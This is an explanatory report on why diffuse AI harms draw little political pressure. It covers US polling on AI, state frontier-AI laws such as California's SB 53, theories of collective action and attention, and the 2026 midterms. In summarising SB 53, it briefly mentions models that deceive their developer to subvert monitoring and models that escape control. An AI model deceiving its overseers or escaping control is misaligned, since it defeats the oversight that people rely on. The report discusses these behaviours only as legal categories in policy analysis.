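# Public salience and legislative attention in the oversight of frontier AI

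## Frontier AI, public attention and the routes to oversight

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, images and code, and people use them for work such as programming, legal drafting and biological research. Since 2025, three US states have enacted safety laws aimed at the companies that build them. The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, though most Americans tell pollsters they want the government to act.

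Two polls from May 2026 seem to conflict. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, in which nearly 8 in 10 called it extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the same month, Gallup asked 1,001 adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Less than half of one per cent, or about five people at most, gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", Gallup's closest category to AI. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), which gives the results of that survey, shows the category at 1% or lower in every month from November 2025 to May 2026. The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* extends the series to September, with no month above 1%.

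### Opinion, salience and intensity

The Fox News figure measures opinion, meaning what people favour. The interviewer raised the subject of AI regulation, and respondents rated its urgency without having to give up anything else for it. Asked this way, Americans largely agree. Balara reports that 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, with 19% for the reverse, and that the parties hardly differ (83% of Democrats, 77% of Republicans). There is less agreement about who should do what. Among voters, 51% assign a great deal of responsibility to the federal government, 54% to the tech industry and 39% to the states. Voters split 51 to 49 on whether the US should coordinate with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans against. The broad majority therefore supports a general direction, which is not good evidence of support for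 any particular bill.

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to other issues. Gallup's open question is a demanding test of it, because respondents have to think of the problem unprompted. In May, 26% named the government or poor leadership, 15% the cost of living and 8% immigration. Choosing from a list is less demanding. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) describes a poll in which 2,527 voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation was picked by 46%, and the national debt and government spending by 13%, in a year when the federal deficit reached $2 trillion. Rating each worry separately is less demanding still, because respondents can say they are very concerned about every item. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) used this kind of question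 and found that half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy and 74% about gas and energy prices.

Gallup's category may miss some of the worry about AI. Gallup could count an answer about machines taking jobs under unemployment (1% in May) and an answer about AI in general under "other non-economic" problems (4%). But even if all those answers had been about AI, the total would have been around 5%, still below immigration. Respondents could also give more than one answer (the May percentages add up to 133), so they could have named AI second or third.

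The question can register changes in public concern within months. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, and mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May. Mentions of technology barely changed over the same period. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the July release, reports them at below 0.5% in six of the year's first seven months.

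Intensity is whether people vote, give money, call a legislator's office or attend a hearing because of an issue. It can be high in a small group even when salience among the whole public is close to zero. In the United States, for example, fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named guns in every month from November 2025 to September 2026, yet politicians handle the subject with great care because a committed minority votes and donates on it. Neither of the May polls measured intensity on AI. A voter who calls regulation "extremely urgent" feels strongly about it but would not necessarily abandon a candidate over it.

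### What counts as frontier AI, and as oversight

Informally, frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, so California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers the law is aimed at. Their competitors include Meta and xAI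 in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

A fixed threshold for defining frontier models becomes outdated as models improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, a model could legally count as a "frontier model" while being far behind the best models. To allow for this, California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes.

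Oversight means the power of an outside body to see, test, correct or punish what a developer does. That body can be a legislature, an agency, an auditor or a court.

Disclosure is the lightest route to oversight. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The company largely chooses what the framework says, but it must then comply with the framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

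Incident reporting covers what goes wrong afterwards. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Under one clause of the definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Loss of control that hurts nobody might still qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in order to subvert monitoring, but only where this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

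An audit lets someone other than the developer check the developer's work. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they use third parties, but they do not have to hire an auditor. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The strongest form of oversight is the power to refuse permission for a model's release or order the model off the market, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft. SB 53 does not grant this power. A developer must publish its report by the day of release, but no official has to approve the model first.

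Liability applies after harm has occurred. A court orders the company to pay the people it injured, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to take care. Civil penalties, which SB 53 also provides for, go to the state and can be imposed even if nobody was injured, for example when a company fails to file a required report.

### Four routes to a rule

A federal statute has the widest reach and faces the most obstacles. Any member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee's chair can kill it by not holding a hearing or a vote. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by petition, but seldom does. If a House committee approves the bill, the majority leadership decides whether it reaches the floor, where it needs a simple majority. In the Senate, debate can continue indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators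 vote to end it, so 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support. The exception for certain budget measures does not cover ordinary safety rules. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Because neither party usually holds 60 Senate seats, a serious bill tends to need sponsors from both. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a law firm's client alert, describes one such bill, the federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard. Any bill that has not cleared every stage by the end of the two-year Congress expires and has to start again, and the current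 Congress ends in early January 2027.

The state route is similar but has fewer points at which a bill can be stopped. A state legislator introduces a bill, committees consider it, both chambers vote (Nebraska has only one) and the governor signs or vetoes it. Most states have no equivalent of the 60-vote rule. The governor can be the decisive obstacle. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, which was built around transparency. A California Assembly committee analysis lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53, Anthropic as a supporter, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according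 to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill.

Crowell & Moring point out that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice covers every major frontier developer in the world. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* accordingly treats California as the test bed for frontier rules in the absence of federal action. Congress can still override state laws by passing its own (pre-emption), and courts can strike them down if they find that a state has exceeded its powers.

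Agencies can also make rules, but only within authority that a legislature has given them. The head of an agency can start the process, sometimes after an order from the president or a petition from outsiders. A federal agency then normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version. The White House can delay a significant rule while reviewing it. Companies can sue to have a rule struck down, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress can repeal a new rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. The main difficulty for frontier AI is that Congress has given no agency a general mandate over these models, so an agency that wants to act must stretch an older law on consumer protection or product safety to cover them.

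An injured person with a lawyer can start a private lawsuit without any politician's consent. In federal court she must have standing, which means a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A judge can dismiss the case, or the company can settle, which pays the plaintiff but sets no precedent. Legislatures can also block such lawsuits by granting an industry immunity. If a case reaches a decision on appeal, lower courts have to follow that decision, so a dispute between two parties produces something close to a general rule.

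### Measuring legislative attention

Legislative attention is the hearings, staff time, bills, votes and floor time that a legislature gives to an issue. Researchers often count bills introduced because the data are easy to get, but this greatly overstates attention. Introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort, and many bills exist so that a member can announce them. In a typical two-year Congress, members introduce more than ten thousand bills, and a few hundred become law. The same text is often introduced in both chambers and again in the next Congress under a new number. A farm bill with one paragraph on AI may also count the same as a bill devoted to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would each count as one bill, although companies have to obey only SB 53.

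Hearings are somewhat better evidence, since a chair who schedules one uses committee time that could have gone to other subjects. Floor votes are better still, because leaders ration floor time and a recorded vote commits members to a position that opponents can use against them. Bills enacted are the hardest measure to inflate, but they can understate legislative attention. Legislators may spend months on a bill that fails at the last stage, or put an AI provision in a huge defence or spending law where a search by title will miss it. A fair reading considers these measures together and gives most weight to those that require legislators to use limited time or take political risks.

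### Sorting the harms

Public attention and the choice of route to oversight both depend on the kind of harm. A harm can be concentrated, falling heavily on a few people, or diffuse, with each of many people bearing a small or uncertain share. It can also be visible or invisible. A harm is invisible in this sense if it has not yet happened, or if the people who bear it cannot readily notice it or trace it to its cause.

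| | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated** | A user dies after long exchanges with a chatbot, and the family finds the transcripts | An employer's AI screening tool wrongly ranks a qualified applicant last, and she receives only a form letter |
| **Diffuse** | Machine-written junk crowds search results and online shops | A new model slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened |

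Much of what frontier laws address falls in the bottom right cell. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

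A hypothetical example shows why such a risk is hard to feel. If a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 Americans, the expected toll is one death, and each of some 340 million residents carries an added risk of about three in a billion. No one would notice that risk or be able to take it to court as a concrete injury. If the attack happened, the harm would immediately move to the top left cell, with identifiable victims and grieving families.

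The family with the transcripts can sue, and the rejected applicant could too if she knew what had happened. For the bottom row, oversight depends mostly on legislatures and agencies. They can act before anyone can prove an injury, but they answer, directly or indirectly, to voters who have other concerns. Incident reporting is partly meant to make invisible harms visible, but in California they become visible mainly to officials. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027.

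## Why harms that are spread thin or hard to see draw little political pressure

Dealing with diffuse harms depends more on legislatures and agencies than dealing with concentrated harms does, yet legislators hear less about diffuse harms. Political scientists have tried to explain this neglect since the 1960s, mostly using cases such as pollution, car safety and consumer prices. They disagree about the cause. Some think the public wants action but cannot organise to get it, while others think politicians have too little time. More sceptical scholars think public demand for action exists mainly in opinion polls.

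### Who has reason to organise

Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a law which benefits a large group benefits all its members, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each member does best if others do the work, so often nobody does it. Olson was disagreeing with many political scientists of the time, who assumed that people who share an interest will form a group to promote it.

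Let V be what the law is worth to the whole group, C the cost of winning it, and F one member's share of the benefit. That member gains by paying for the campaign alone only if F × V is greater than C. In a group of three companies, one may well meet this condition, but in a group of millions nobody does, even when V is many times larger than C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that frontier models impose an expected harm of $10 billion on 250 million American adults, or $40 each. A rule that would prevent the harm would cost five developers $20 million each, or $100 million in all, a hundredth of its benefit. An adult who spends an hour writing to her senator might raise the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, which is worth four thousandths of a cent to her. A developer that spends $1 million on lobbyists and lowers the rule's chance by ten percentage points saves an expected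 $2 million. Each developer therefore gains by lobbying even if the other four do nothing, while the letter isn't worth an adult's hour. The example also assumes that adults know about their expected $40 loss, which they wouldn't if the harm were invisible.

Olson argued that a large group can still organise if it can compel people to pay, as some trade unions could, or if it offers "selective incentives", benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or a professional journal. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that people join for other reasons. People exposed to the risks of frontier AI have no such organisation, and the groups that campaign on their behalf depend largely on philanthropic money.

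The same imbalance can continue after a law has passed. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, regulated companies have a more concentrated economic interest than the public does, and this encourages regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their burdens fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. He associated each combination with a different kind of politics.

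| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers pay for standards that protect every driver |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: passengers pay higher fares because a regulator shields airlines from competition | Majoritarian politics: most people pay into Social Security and most draw from it |

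A frontier safety law is like the car standards in that a handful of developers pay for it and everyone else becomes slightly safer. Wilson expected such laws to be rare, because the people who pay will fight them and the people who benefit will hardly notice. A federal law that only blocked state AI rules would be closer to client politics, since the developers would gain a great deal and each resident of the affected states would lose a little protection.

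Olson's argument would be hard to defend if large, unorganised groups regularly defeated organised companies without help from a donor, campaigner or disaster. Anthropic's support for SB 53 already counts against the crudest version of the argument, in which every company fights every rule. But Anthropic was publishing a safety framework before the law required one, so the law added little to its burden while placing the same duty on its rivals.

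### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business loses some of its political advantage when the public pays attention, whereas Olson's argument implies roughly the same advantage either way. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whether the left or the right governed. He argues that few voters followed the subject, so politicians had no votes to win by mastering takeover law and left the details to people who already knew them, most of whom worked for or with the companies. Managers did worse on executive pay. They still had their expertise and contacts, but the issue angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to overrule them.

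Frontier AI is technical, and the US government has few experts of its own. *Law Proofing the Future* cites an April 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and blamed uncompetitive pay. Officials who lack expertise are likely to get much of their information from the companies they oversee.

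Business can also have influence without changing anyone's vote, if legislators already think about a subject in the industry's terms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. It codes the hearings statement by statement for shared assumptions about technological progress and for industry-dominated ideas of the public interest. One researcher did the coding, and another might have found different themes. The senators did not confine themselves to the industry's agenda, since one hearing dealt with journalism, one with election deepfakes and one with the views of insiders. Six hearings are a good deal of attention from a single subcommittee, but no general law on frontier AI followed.

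Whether AI is a quiet issue depends on the measure. Culpepper relied mainly on newspaper coverage, which has been heavy for AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But very few people name AI when Gallup asks an open question about the country's main problems. Culpepper's book gives little guidance on who wins when an issue gets heavy coverage but few voters consider it a main problem. If politicians' fear of losing votes is what restrains companies, the Gallup measure seems more relevant.

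Culpepper's argument would be weaker if developers lost on questions that hardly anyone followed, or if they kept winning on questions that had come to decide votes.

### Limited attention

Harms that are spread thin or hard to see may go unaddressed even if no one blocks action on them, because legislatures have limited time and the public can worry about only so many things at once.

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), an essay about the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. At first, experts know about the problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest fades, and another issue takes over. After that, the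 problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes created at the peak are still at work.

Downs expected this cycle only where most people do not suffer much from the problem, its causes bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting enough to hold an audience. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have suffered acute harm and a great many use the products. The third is less certain, because stories about machines escaping control can hold an audience.

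John Kingdon studied attention inside government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on nearly 250 interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy. He concluded that three streams run through Washington more or less independently: problems that officials have noticed through statistics, complaints or crises; proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years; and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A law becomes likely when someone joins the three during a "policy window", a short period in which politicians are ready to act. The window may close before anyone has drafted a bill, so advocates do best if they already have a text.

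There is evidence that Congress follows the public's priorities. *Who Leads?* cites earlier research by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who compared answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem with the topics of congressional hearings. For the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade, changes in the share of people naming an issue correlated highly with changes in its share of hearings. If this pattern holds, AI should get very little of Congress's time, since so few people name technology. But the correlation does not show whether the public influences Congress or Congress influences the public, since hearings also make news. Gallup's question can also miss subjects that people think are very important but do not yet see as problems.

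Officials' views of AI changed early, without any disaster. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI was higher in 2023, after adjusting for age, education, gender, race and party. The obvious possible cause is the release of ChatGPT between the surveys, though a comparison of two years cannot rule out others. This change in what officials favoured does not show that they spent more time on AI.

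The policy proposals in Kingdon's model also matter, because politicians in a hurry take what is available. *Looking through a policy window* examines whether US federal AI policy pursued the usual innovation policy aims of economic growth and geopolitical strength or put social and ethical aims first. Advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting their concerns into the discussion, but policymakers added those concerns to the traditional strategy instead of replacing it. Advocates can therefore win attention for a problem and still see someone else's policy adopted.

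If a lack of public attention prevents legislation, a burst of attention should produce a law, provided that a bill is ready and a majority is willing to pass it. If no law followed under those conditions, that would point to organised opposition instead. A steady flow of laws without public attention would also count against this explanation.

### Missing victims

Some psychologists argue that people neglect diffuse harms because they sympathize much more with a particular person in distress than with victims they know only as a number.

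*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known test of whether people give more to one identified victim than to many described by statistics. The researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. Each filled in an unrelated survey and received five one-dollar bills, along with a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about starvation in Africa, and others had a photograph and a short description of one girl. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

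Those averages come from the half of the participants who saw only the letter. The other half first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson lowered the average gift for the girl to $1.36 and hardly changed the average for the statistical victims, which was $1.26. This suggests that campaigners cannot simply reason people into caring about diffuse harms.

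The experiment had weaknesses. The letters differed in several ways at once, since one had a face and a story and the other had figures. Participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt also did not differ significantly between the letters, although sympathy was supposed to explain the difference in giving.

Later research has found little support for the finding. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which corresponds to about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt by Maier and colleagues (2024) to repeat the experiment. They estimated that identifiability explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared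 with 6% in the original. In a related experiment, a single victim with a name and a face drew more donations than other victims did. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists its one replication, by Majumder and colleagues (2024), as a failure too.

Identified victims may still matter in politics, for reasons that have little to do with donations. A mother whose son has died can testify at a hearing, talk to reporters, meet her representative and sue. Nobody can do these things on behalf of a three-in-a-billion increase in risk. The failed replications don't undermine this explanation, but it differs from the original claim because it is about who can act rather than what people feel.

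*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on how state legislators respond to outreach about AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices sent a story and 28% higher among those sent expert information.

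The researchers' account of the experiment, available at the Living Library, describes some of the stories. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about competition between the United States and China, which has no victim. The experiment therefore shows that stories interest legislators, but not that victims do, and facts worked nearly as well as stories. Opening a link also takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

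SB 53 counts against this explanation, because California enacted it to guard against catastrophes that had not happened, and the absence of victims did not prevent a law. The evidence against the explanation would be stronger if deaths linked to chatbots, with grieving parents to speak about them, led to no more legislation than risks with no identifiable victims.

### Weak attitudes

The explanations so far assume that people want something done. The political scientist Philip Converse gave reason to doubt that survey answers show that they do. His essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews, though overall opinion did not move. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with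 the 10 in 20 expected from guessing.

Converse thought that on some questions a small group of people had firm opinions and a large group answered more or less at random, because they had no opinion but did not like to admit it. If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and the rest flip a coin each time, the proportion who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so on this simple model seven in ten respondents had no real opinion. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the same instability, since people with settled views may answer a vague question differently on different days.

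If Converse is right about AI, politicians have little real opinion to ignore, but the Fox News poll suggests that many people do hold firm views. Coin-flip answers pull results towards 50–50, yet 80% of respondents put protecting the public first. By the same formula, at least 60% must have had a firm opinion to produce that result, even if all of them put protecting the public first. Guessing could account for far more of the near-even split on coordinating with other countries.

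However, people without an opinion may still lean the same way. Asked to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, someone who has never thought about AI will probably choose protecting the public because it sounds like the responsible answer. A lopsided survey result can therefore come from people who have barely thought about the question.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 in the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. This one asked about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international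 rules to national ones. Random answers would have cancelled out, so these preferences reflect at least some real opinion. But the experiment cannot show how firmly people hold these views, or whether they would raise the subject themselves.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on political demand. It reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers measured what participants knew about AI and automation and what economic effects they expected, then showed them competing political narratives about those effects. The narratives moved policy preferences in the directions one would expect, but made people less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. The researchers conclude that politicians have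 good reason to hesitate before making AI a bigger issue.

This fits Converse's account, since a single message changed people's preferences but the new preferences did not lead to action. It also goes beyond Converse by suggesting that campaigning on AI can lower the number of people who act. Two features of the study limit how widely the result applies. The narratives were about jobs and the economy, where people can see both gains and losses, and a story about a dead teenager or a stolen weapon design might have a different effect. Reading a message in a survey is also milder than months of news coverage.

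Converse's explanation would be much less convincing if the same people gave the same survey answers on AI a year apart, after hearing the opposing arguments. Large numbers of voters abandoning a candidate over AI would be even stronger evidence against it.

### When diffuse interests win

Diffuse interests sometimes win, as they did with US laws on clean air, car safety and food additives. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because somebody has to act for beneficiaries who will not act for themselves. His entrepreneur is a politician, official or campaigner who dramatises a problem, often with the help of a scandal, and puts the industry on the defensive. The standard example is Ralph Nader, a lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked car makers in 1965. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, this became public, and in 1966 Congress passed a car safety law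 with no votes against it.

Political entrepreneurs get round Olson's collective action problem because they gain privately from supplying a public benefit, whether their motive is fame, office or conviction. Scott Wiener, who tried again after a veto, fits this description. But the theory can explain almost any outcome after the event, because a law's passage can be attributed to an entrepreneur and its failure to the lack of a good enough one. To be useful, the theory has to predict where entrepreneurs will appear. A reasonable guess is legislatures where one member can easily get a bill to a vote, which would make entrepreneurs more likely in the states than in Congress.

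Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist, goes further in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), arguing that diffuse interests often do well and that concentration can be a handicap. People tend to suspect an industry's motives when it asks for a favour, and they are readier to trust an advocate for consumers or patients. On Trumbull's account, legitimacy decides the outcome, and companies often have to gain it by allying with activists or officials around some story about the general good. The alliance of advocacy groups and Anthropic behind SB 53 looks like one of these coalitions, as does an industry campaign that presents pre-emption as a way to beat China.

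Olson explains why the public does not organise. Trumbull replies that it may not need to, because politicians and officials can gain from acting on its behalf. They disagree about how often this happens. Trumbull's cases, many of them from consumer protection, are ones in which diffuse interests found defenders, so they cannot show how often none appeared. Diffuse harms that nobody took up are harder to study because they leave few documents.

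State legislators took up AI before most voters had thought about it. In *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of how legislators voted on AI bills. The researchers identified 181 bills in many states, in data that ended in 2022. Public pressure is very unlikely to have produced them, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The count doesn't show who benefited, though, because an AI bill may restrict an industry, subsidise it or set up a committee.

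### Does policy follow opinion more closely when voters care?

Most of these explanations imply that politicians would do more about AI if voters cared more about it. The general evidence supports this, with some large exceptions.

In a 2003 review of published research, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases studied, and that the effect was important in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained when studies accounted for interest groups and elites. Burstein warned against generalising, because researchers mostly study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about issues that people care about.

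In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies in eight areas across the American states. States with more public support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but a state's policy matched what most of its residents wanted only about half the time. Salience was among the factors that most improved the match. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, looked at seven prominent questions in health and immigration and found that the gap between opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat but remained. States were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was lopsided. Frontier AI has a lopsided majority but low salience, so this research does not clearly predict whether policy will follow opinion.

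*Democracy's Denominator* tests Burstein's warning. It started with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looked for polls about them, whereas most studies start with polls and then check what happened to policy. Public opinion had little or no relationship with policy overall, and the relationship was negative on highly salient issues in the news. One possible reason is that an issue stays in the news partly because the public has not got its way. The finding matters for AI because polls on AI mostly show support for a general direction, while legislators vote on particular audits, penalties and definitions.

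More public attention can also make an issue partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) studies how state policymaking on AI, which at first appeared bipartisan, became partisan. A partisan bill can still pass in a state where one party controls both chambers and the governorship, but it could fail in the US Senate, with its 60-vote threshold. A campaign that made voters care about AI might therefore help bills pass in the states and hurt their chances in Congress, depending on whether the parties had taken opposite sides by then.

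### Predictions for the cases

The explanations overlap, and more than one can be true of the same case. They lead to different expectations all the same.

| Explanation | US elections and Congress | State, British and EU laws | The Hugging Face breach and the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective action** (Olson) | Developers' money and lobbying outweigh a large but unorganised majority | Laws pass where donors or campaigners do the organising, and developers then seek delay or pre-emption | Lawyers take death cases that could bring large damages, and few take cases over diffuse harm |
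| **Quiet politics** (Culpepper) | Developers win while few votes depend on AI, and lose ground if that changes | Developers do best in technical drafting and worst in public fights | Developers lose influence for as long as the breach holds public attention |
| **Limited attention** (Downs, Kingdon) | The cost of living and war crowd AI out | Governments with a bill ready and time to pass it go first | Hearings follow the breach quickly, then interest fades unless a bill is ready |
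| **Missing victims** | Candidates talk about children and chatbots more than about catastrophe | Child-safety rules pass more easily than frontier rules | The deaths lead to more legislation than the breach |
| **Weak attitudes** (Converse) | Few voters change their vote over AI, even when candidates campaign on it | Governments delay or weaken laws without losing support | Polls move after bad news and soon move back |
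| **Diffuse interests can win** (Wilson, Trumbull) | Ambitious politicians in both parties take up AI safety | Determined sponsors pass laws over industry objections | Campaigners use particular events to win general rules |

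## The 2026 US midterms: what voters said about AI and what they voted on

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. Pollsters asked voters about AI many times in the months before the election and again as they voted. The share who said AI mattered to their vote ranged from under 1% to 56%, depending on the question.

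### From under 1% to 56%

The lowest figure comes from a New York Times and Siena University poll that asked 1,503 likely voters which one issue would matter most to their vote. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times's report, puts the share naming AI or data centres at less than 1%. Data centres are the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* gives the count as 11 people, which is 0.7%. Sampling error alone would allow a true share of roughly 0.4% to 1.3%.

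The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dates this poll to October, but Infobae gives the interview dates as 8 to 13 September. The difference matters because AI safety became a much bigger political subject in the ten days after the pollsters settled their questions, according to the analysis in El País. A later poll might therefore have found more than 11 people.

Few voters probably considered AI the most important issue. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% picked AI as the biggest issue and 29% picked the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that by election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

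Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October and asked them to rate, one at a time, how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. Cato Institute reports that AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of only climate change. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important and 50% said the same of healthcare, compared with 47% for the war in Iran, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change. The share for AI and data centres must therefore lie between 29% and roughly 40%.

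Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,062 adults for its pre-election survey, from 28 September to 4 October. Among registered voters, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government.

The highest figure, 56%, comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

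| Poll | Interviews | What voters did | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena | 1,503 likely voters, 8–13 September | Named the one issue most important to their vote | Under 1% named AI or data centres | A newspaper and a university |
| Gallup | 1,057 registered voters, 1–19 October | Rated each of 11 issues | AI and data centres 10th | Gallup |
| Pew | Registered voters among 5,062 adults, 28 September–4 October | Rated each of 16 issues | 44% called AI very important, 11th | Pew, a non-profit |
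| NBC exit poll | People who had voted, up to and on 3 November | Said how big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major | News organisations |

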